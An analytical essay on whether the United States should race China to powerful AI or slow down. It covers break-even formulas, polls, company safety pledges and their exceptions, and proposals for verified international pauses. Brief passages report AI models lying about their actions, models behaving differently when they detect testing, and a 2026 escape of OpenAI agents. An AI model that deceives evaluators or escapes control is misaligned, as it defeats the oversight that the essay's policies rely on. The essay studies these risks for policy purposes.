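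The paper also argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. This is weak evidence about the countries in the model. Trump revoked that order in 2025, and people who sign a letter or answer a poll may have come to believe that a disaster is more likely without believing that it would be worse. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a halt, but readers can check the mathematics themselves.

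### How bad a Chinese lead would be

During the Cold War, some Americans said "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might reason the same way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Reasoning this way amounts to setting *v* at 0 or lower. At 0, only the number of safe American leads counts, so racing is the better choice in the first example, with 72 such leads to 63.

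A value of zero is very hard to defend for most kinds of Chinese lead. More than a billion people live under China's government now, and few of them would say that their lives are worthless. Extinction would kill them along with everyone else. If China led in AI, it might also sell more software, set technical standards and spy more effectively without ruling anyone new.

The frightening outcome is that China gains a decisive advantage and uses it to impose its system on the world. Suppose a Chinese lead had a 20% chance of ending this way, and that this outcome would be worth 0.1, while an ordinary Chinese lead would be worth 0.9. The average would then be 0.74, which is well above the break-even point in the first example but just below the break-even point in the example where Chinese AI is more dangerous.

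How long such rule would last matters at least as much as how harsh it would be. Suppose life under the regime is worth 0.3, and the regime has a 1% chance each year of falling, after which the value of life returns to 1. Over the next 1,000 years, the regime would last about 100 years on average, and *v* would be 0.93. Over the next 50 years, *v* would be only 0.45, because the regime would take up most of that time on average. If AI made the regime permanent, *v* would be 0.3 over any period.

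Aschenbrenner fears a robot army, which might protect a totalitarian regime from revolts and coups, and a decisive advantage over every other country would protect it from defeat in war. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, given how much superintelligence could help a government coerce and manipulate people. But nobody has seen a government with these powers, and even a regime that never faced a revolt could change its policies after a leader died.

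An American lead could also end in dictatorship, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Suppose a Chinese lead is worth 0.4 and there is a 30% chance that an American one would turn out just as badly. The American lead is then worth 0.82 on average, and the Chinese lead is 0.49 times as good. That would be just enough to make caution better than racing in the first example. At a 10% chance, the Chinese lead would be only 0.43 times as good, and racing would still be better.

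### How likely a catastrophe is, and how much a delay helps

Experts disagree about the risk by far more than enough to change the formula's result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. An older survey gave a 31% chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. The paper's 15% takes these figures into account, but they cover different outcomes, since a bad outcome could be much milder than extinction.

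The next table keeps the chances of leading from the first example and assumes that caution always halves the risk.

| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Caution is better if *v* is above |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.19 |
| 40% | Any value from 0 to 1 |

Someone who puts the risk of losing control of AI at 2% should race unless they hardly care who leads. If they put it at 40%, they should be cautious even if they consider a Chinese lead as bad as extinction, because caution also gives the United States a better chance of ending up safely ahead. Many disputes that seem to be about China may come from different estimates of this risk.

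Estimating how much risk a delay would remove is even harder. In Gan's model, a year's pause removes most of the risk only if the leader's success also ends the danger from its rival's AI. That is an assumption about what happens after the pause, and no experiment can yet show whether it is true.

Developers can check whether a known fault, such as a model lying about its actions, disappears from the next version. But the chance of a catastrophe also depends on faults they haven't found. Rendall and colleagues note that the newest systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. A model might therefore pass more tests after a six-month delay without being much safer. If a delay removed no risk and only let China catch up, the break-even point would be 1, and there would be no case for delaying.

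A delay does more good if people know what to do with it. A company that has found a dangerous fault and has a plausible fix can get a lot out of a three-month delay, while a company with general unease and no research plan may learn very little in a year.

### Objections to the method

The obvious objection is that the numbers are made up. The break-even point is 0.19 if racing carries a 30% risk that caution would halve, but 0.94 if racing carries a 5% risk that caution would cut by a quarter. Neither pair of figures is absurd, so an official who has already decided what to do can easily find inputs that support the decision.

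That is a good reason not to base a policy on a calculated difference of a few hundredths. But anyone who says that a delay is too risky is making the same guesses without stating them. The formula is most useful for testing whether a person's beliefs are consistent. For example, an official who accepts all the figures in the first example and thinks a Chinese lead would be half as good as an American one can't consistently favour racing.

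Another objection is that the formula treats the decision as final, even though a country can reverse a slowdown but not an extinction. This difference matters most when waiting would reveal how large the danger is.

For example, suppose the risk from racing is equally likely to be 2% or 38%, an average of 20%, and caution would halve it in either case. If *v* is 0.4, racing has an expected value of 0.752 and caution 0.738, so a country that must decide today should race. Suppose instead that a short delay would reveal the true risk but lower the chance of leading by five percentage points under either policy. The country could then race if the risk were 2% and choose caution if it were 38%. Its expected value would rise to 0.766, so the delay would be worthwhile.

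This argument depends on getting a reliable answer during the delay and being able to recover from falling behind. If China could use a short lead to establish permanent rule, as Aschenbrenner and others fear, delay would risk an irreversible loss too. But people would still be alive under such a dictatorship, and there would be some chance, however small, that it would eventually end.

The formula also doesn't specify whose values to use. About four fifths of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China. A catastrophe would kill them too, but many of them may care less than Americans do about which of the two countries leads. With the numbers from the first example, an American who sets *v* at 0.3 would prefer racing (0.744 against 0.711 for caution), while a Brazilian who sets it at 0.9 would prefer caution (0.873 against 0.792 for racing). The American government could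 therefore act entirely in its own citizens' interests and still impose a gamble that most of the world's people would refuse.

But foreigners don't all have the same interests. Many people in Taiwan would probably set *v* lower than most Americans do. Caution also imposes a risk on people who had no say, because a rival could come to dominate them too. So the lack of consent can't rule out either policy by itself. The objection is stronger when a government takes a large risk of killing everyone for an advantage that mainly benefits its own country, and stronger still when a private company does so.

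### What Americans say when pollsters ask

In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered American voters what the top priority for US policy on AI development should be. Of these, 80% chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that majorities in every group preferred caution, though men, Republicans and older voters were more likely than others to choose speed.

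The question mentions China, but the careful option doesn't mention losing the lead, so voters could have chosen it while hoping to keep the lead. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about the trade-off more directly. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might cede its lead to China. More Republicans agreed than disagreed. But in the firm's survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier, most also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China down.

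Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports the same combination in a Gallup survey. Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to keep its safety and security rules for AI even if that slowed development, while 9% wanted faster development even if that meant fewer rules. Yet 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The question about speed and safety rules didn't mention China.

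The main counterexample is a Politico poll from September 2026, reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). In the poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

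Mentioning China changes some minds. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points, to 33%, after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, but 50% still preferred limits.

Voters' answers also depend on the alternative they are offered. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 57% supported banning local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative was data centres with safety rules. The institute campaigns for caution, and it recruited people through opt-in web panels, which are less reliable than random samples, but neither fact easily explains a 19-point difference within one survey.

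People also put safety ahead of competition when they rate each goal separately. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults for its September 2026 poll, which had a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents didn't have to choose between the goals, so the results show their priorities but not what they would give up for them.

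Support for safety rules also doesn't mean support for a long halt. Alexander estimates that a package of testing and reporting rules would use up only a few days of the lead, which a voter could easily accept while rejecting a year's pause. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much support depends on the measure proposed. 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. When offered four choices about pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

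## Holding back without a rival's agreement: company pledges and their exceptions

The United States has no federal law setting the safety standards that most of those voters want, so each company still largely decides for itself how careful to be. The biggest developers have promised, in published policies, to put certain safeguards in place before they train or release a dangerous model. Several of these promises are conditional commitments, which lapse or loosen if rivals don't hold back too.

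### What the exceptions allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 ranks dangerous abilities as High or Critical and requires safeguards for each level. If another developer releases a model with such abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. After its agents escaped in 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this wording may change.

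Anthropic has widened its exception. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. It would loosen this commitment only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it added an exception for a more ordinary situation. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

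In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It argued that if one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Billy Perrigo of *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Perrigo reported that the company would delay development only if it both believed it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

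Google DeepMind has the loosest wording. It wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", but didn't specify how many rivals must fall short or by how much.

The policies also differ in how much a company must know before it uses the exception. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has acted, while Anthropic's 2024 policy let it use the exception if it forecast that a rival was about to act. Companies hide their unreleased models from each other, so such a forecast is easy to make and hard to disprove. The condition in Anthropic's newer policy has a different weakness. When three American companies are roughly level, as they were in October 2026, each can reasonably say that it isn't the leader and doesn't have to delay.

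### Whether a pledge with an exception is worth anything

Companies defend these exceptions by arguing that a careful company that falls behind protects nobody, because its customers move to a less careful rival, its researchers lose access to the newest models, and governments stop asking for its advice. Amodei's *Part 2* adds that a leading company can spread good practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for a company that is ahead.

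Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains aren't worth the race to superintelligence. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company that isn't leading can still draw rivals towards better safety practices, though less strongly.

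The exceptions make more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone design a virus, a terrorist can use it, and a second company's safeguards prevent very little. But a rival's escaped agents don't make a company's own agents any less likely to escape. Suppose two companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of their AI. The chance that at least one does is 19%. If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to about 11%, close to the 10% risk from the other company alone. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore rule out using the exception for loss of control, though OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

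Exceptions also weaken each other. If every company's pledge lets it relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, none has to keep its original safeguards once one rival cuts corners. Suppose three companies have safeguards at levels 10, 8 and 3 on some scale, and the two more careful ones each promise only to stay a point above the next company down. The second company can drop to 4, and then the first can drop to 5. Both have kept their promises, but the least careful company has determined how safe all three are.

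Some conditional promises can still be useful. In a trust game, "we will if you will" is a sensible offer, but it works only if rivals can check each other and the promise becomes stricter when they join in. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses only set out how a company may do less.

### Amodei's three steps and the limit

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a plan that starts with one company and ends with an agreement between governments:

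1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside inspectors ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may progress unchecked. Amodei expects this to need government help because some forms of it are legally difficult.
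3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Inspectors make it possible for a rival to believe a promise to slow down, though they don't slow anything down by themselves.

Amodei also limits the second step. As Bauschard summarises it, democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed further, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei warns that these projects would take the safety risks that American companies are trying to avoid and, if those risks did not materialise, could dominate democracies militarily. The plan is therefore a conditional commitment for a whole country. To allow for such a slowdown,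 Amodei wants stricter chip controls, more action against smuggling and better security for models.

The limit is hard to apply because recent estimates of the lead range from about three to eight months. Bauschard also points out that one country can lead on model performance while the other leads in robots or factories. He accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control but assuming that it would obey Beijing. This criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei also mentions the danger of Chinese developers losing control.

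The limit may also conflict with the purpose of the plan. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he also writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so his limit, taken literally, allows a year at most. The two figures are compatible if China still depends heavily on copying, since catch-up time could then be about twice the raw lead. Otherwise, the United States would need a longer lead or China's cooperation.

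### The delay and the 14-day wait

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei went beyond promises of inspection and said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

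Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", explaining that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over a competitor and 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay of its big training run until January postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that Anthropic's researchers can still test ideas on smaller models and improve existing ones during the delay, and the January run can include whatever they discover. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates how long dangerous capabilities are postponed.

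Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because one is describing a company's product schedule and the other the progress of AI. A customer may wait six weeks longer for a better model even if research loses only a few days. If so, the delay also barely reduced the lead over China, since three days is less than 2% of a six-month lead. Its main benefit would come from what Anthropic did with the time. Preventing theft of the new model or making it less deceptive would be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived only days later.

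Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei says this prevents "the tightest version" of the loop in which each new model immediately starts improving the next (quoted in Reece 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The wait also gives people time to study a model before using it to help build its successor. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days.

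Suppose each new model does research twice as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, the old model does seven days' worth of the new model's work, so the company loses only seven days. Over six generations of models, it would lose 42 days. If the old model were 80% as fast as the new one, the company would lose less than three days per wait.

Two groups have estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's much more detailed takeoff model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also find that waiting has a limited effect because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind.

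| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland's figures assume that the wait applies throughout the takeoff, and the longer figure also assumes that it applies to every small improvement. He calls both figures highly uncertain. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up, would slow AI more than the six-week delay. But neither comes close to the year or two that Amodei wanted, and an experiment by one company can end at any time.

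### Too much, too little, or for the wrong reasons

Leavy, who called the September plan a gift to China, believes there are two ways to win the AI race and that the plan threatens both. One is to reach superintelligence first. The other is to own the open model that everyone else builds on, where he thinks China already leads. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy argues that Amodei wants every model to have an owner who can withdraw it, which is impossible once the weights are public. If that requirement became law, it would put American open models at a disadvantage. His objection applies less to what Anthropic has done so far, which restricts only its own, closed models.

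The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, accepts that Amodei may be right about the danger but objects that the United States would have to hold back before it could know whether China would do the same. It quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. Going first is risky, but Amodei's limit is meant to keep any ground lost smaller than the lead, and a country can stop holding back if it sees its rival catching up. The risk is greater if China is hiding its progress.

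Others think Anthropic has hardly slowed at all. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had taken the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he decided 85 was more accurate. He wants the car to stop. Lifland also wants a pause, as soon as possible, to buy time for negotiations with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. If China proved determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing the race.

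Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His disagreement with Lifland is mostly about how hard the safety problem is. If a year of careful work is enough, a leading country can finish it before rivals catch up, but if the work takes ten years, no company or country can finish it alone without being overtaken.

Chinese critics focused on the motive behind the September essay. China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation on pacing while using chip restrictions to widen the American lead.

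*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that the real aim is to preserve market dominance. The analyst Zhang Xiaorong told the newspaper that the leading companies want to turn a short-term technical lead into permanent barriers for everyone else. They can afford audits and safety tests more easily than smaller competitors can. The newspaper also points out that Amodei published his essay the day after news that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that the company had just signed huge contracts for more compute. The newspaper reasons that Anthropic would have slowed down if it believed in doing so.

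Anthropic's delay in November is only a partial answer to that last point if it postponed dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The charge about barriers fits some parts of the plan better than others. Embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait restrict Anthropic but not its competitors. Expensive common standards could protect the leaders if they applied to everyone, but much less if they applied only to companies training the largest models. The details of the rules therefore matter more than Amodei's sincerity, which outsiders can't check.

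### A race between three companies

One careful company can't do much if the others keep going. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much it can do, using his takeoff model with three identical AI companies. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

The three companies compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. If they are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance. A catastrophe at any of them destroys everything for all three.

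Each company decides whether waiting another month is worthwhile:

1. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to it, because money now is worth more than money later. It is worth another 2.5% because the company's odds of winning the prize improve. Waiting a month therefore costs it 2.75%.
2. By slowing down alone, a company reduces only its own third of the danger. It will therefore wait only if the same delay by all three would lower the total hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points.
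3. Under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every company, nobody gains or loses ground. Waiting then costs only the 0.25%, so it is worthwhile for a much smaller reduction in danger.

The companies therefore keep slowing down under a common rule long after they would have stopped on their own. The results are dramatic:

| | Compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
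|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If just one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. By the paper's formulas, the careful company would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%. A promise by all three to slow down wouldn't last either, because each would gain by breaking it.

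The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed are assumptions carried over from the takeoff model, and Gan sets the value of being early so that racing companies choose to spend 50% of their compute on research. Gan's model therefore assumes, rather than shows, that real companies race this hard, and estimates how much slower they would go under a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

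Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's work, the companies in the model also can't change their minds when they see what the others are doing. The model's companies ignore the money they earn from customers during the takeoff, which real companies need. They also count a catastrophe only as the loss of their own business, and would race less if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

The model contains no foreign competitors, which is its most important omission for a dispute about China. A common rule for American companies that stretched the takeoff from 18 months to 69 would add more than four years, far longer than any estimate of the American lead. The version that limits the delay to 12 months is more realistic, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. In that version, a common rule would remove 28 percentage points of risk, compared with 18 for one company that nearly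 stops.

### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of checks. It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, assign an internal team to make sure the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

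The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though the signers suggested that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before by going faster, and the race doesn't slow.

The checks could still make AI safer if they led companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, if every company raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, slightly more than if one company almost stopped its capability research. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond to the lower danger by racing harder, spending all the remaining 75% of their compute on capability research. That leaves no compute for serving customers, so the speed-up in the model is probably too large. But the accord doesn't require any particular amount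 of safety work, and the companies don't have to publish the results of their audits.

### The antitrust obstacle

If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition. A promise by the three leading developers to release better models less often could look like an agreement to limit output. Customers would wait longer for better products, whatever the companies' reasons.

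On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown"). Supporting the same policy in public is not normally enough to prove an agreement, and the executives had good reason to speak to the government as well as to each other. But even a weak lawsuit can make a company's lawyers wary of further meetings.

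Antitrust law treats some kinds of cooperation more leniently than others. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Shared methods for testing whether a model can help build a weapon should be much easier to defend under that rule than a shared limit on training. Even so, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the regular meetings under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

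Conditional commitments raise a problem under this law. For a pledge to reassure rivals, a company has to state clearly what it will do if they slow down too, but the more precise the statement, the more it resembles an offer to make a deal. A company can avoid the problem by slowing down alone, as Anthropic did in November, but this option achieves the least.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is probably right about inspections and most research, but a joint limit on speed is more likely to need a waiver or a law. If Congress set the limit, companies could obey it without agreeing with each other to do so, and a company that wanted to race would have to obey it too.

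## Mutual restraint between the United States and China

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could bind DeepSeek and Moonshot as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas a limit set by Congress would bind only the two American companies. If both countries stopped capability research on the same day, neither would lose ground to the other by being careful. Such an agreement would be arms control, which Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls "an old and simple idea".

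In Gan's takeoff model, a joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone. A leader pausing alone has to restart at that point, but a joint pause can continue, lowering the chance to 7% if it lasts 24 months and 2.3% if it lasts 36. These figures assume that both countries keep their word, and that the first to finish the takeoff also ends the danger from the other's AI.

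Neither government would take the other at its word. One party could gain a lead through a breakout, a secret advance made while the other keeps to the agreement. So the agreement needs limits that inspectors can check, monitoring that can find a violation, and a response window long enough for a country to detect and answer a breakout before it loses its position. American officials faced the same problem in 1989, when they assessed how to verify the START nuclear treaty. Gan notes that they distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and responding in time.

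### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might slow AI development together. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, but this scenario, which it calls Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

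1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is fairly easy, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
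4. Companies continue to train models in these data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work on safety.

Even with the ceiling, the economy in the story roughly doubles every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group.

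The group expects China to agree because China would share America's fears and, as the country losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. An American president might refuse because a tie would erase America's lead. A president who is confident of winning would want a tie only if very worried about AI.

Alexander gives several reasons for not going even more slowly. Agreements between rivals don't last forever. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project could also use the missing 1.5% of chips to slowly build something dangerous, though the group calculates that this would take more than a decade. As chips and methods improve, dangerous AI might eventually need only the sort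 of hardware a university owns, which no inspector could track.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants much stricter limits. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and training with fewer would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the agreement would ban new training runs at a scale companies have already passed.

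Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size, running at half its top speed, would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. Fifty such clusters working together could reach it in about two weeks if they lost no time to coordination. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists this kind of distributed training among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

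The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but think the compute limits would fail without it. They cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in about four years, too few to require approval. Barnett cites estimates as high as a 60-fold reduction a year, which would have the same effect in just over a year.

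Governments would check the research ban by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If a country kept breaking the rules, the others could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt its AI projects. The halt would last until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems, which might take decades.

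Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose the benefits of better AI, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also admit that the political will doesn't exist.

The two proposals differ most over research. Under Plan A, companies would share everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their safety work. A commenter on the announcement objected that open research would probably produce a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, after which monitoring big data centres would achieve little. Kokotajlo replied that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy wouldn't solve the problem either, because if only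 the two governments knew such a method, each could use it without the other finding out.

Progress since 2025 has made the institute's draft harder to carry out. A ban on training large models doesn't stop people from using the ones they already have, and AI now does a growing share of AI research. Inspectors can interview human researchers, but they would also have to monitor what existing models were doing. Preventing a dangerous model from being trained is also much easier than putting it out of use afterwards. Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so no country could prove that it had destroyed every copy.

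### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan tests agreements like these with a game in which each country decides first whether to accept monitoring and then whether to cheat. As in his prisoner's dilemma, each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, and a country that advances while its rival waits scores 3.2.

Monitoring changes the choice because a cheat might get caught. If that happens in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in the race, with 1.0 each. The calculation takes three steps:

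1. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if its rival catches it and 3.2 if not. If the chance of getting caught is 32%, this is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. So a 32% chance is just enough to deter it.
2. Inspectors need more frequent checks to reach 32% in a short response window than in a long one. Halving the window doubles the amount of monitoring, and the bill.
3. Each country gains 1.5 points by pausing instead of racing. If monitoring costs more than that, it would rather race.

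An agreement can therefore hold only if each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it loses to the monitoring needed to deter a breakout. At the start of the pause, the response window is 12 months, the time the follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Monitoring for a window that long reduces each country's gain by 0.86 points, which still leaves both better off than they would be without an agreement.

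In the model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, although neither country's AI improves. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and needs less time to catch up with the leader.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of monitoring, in points | Advantage over racing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
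| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

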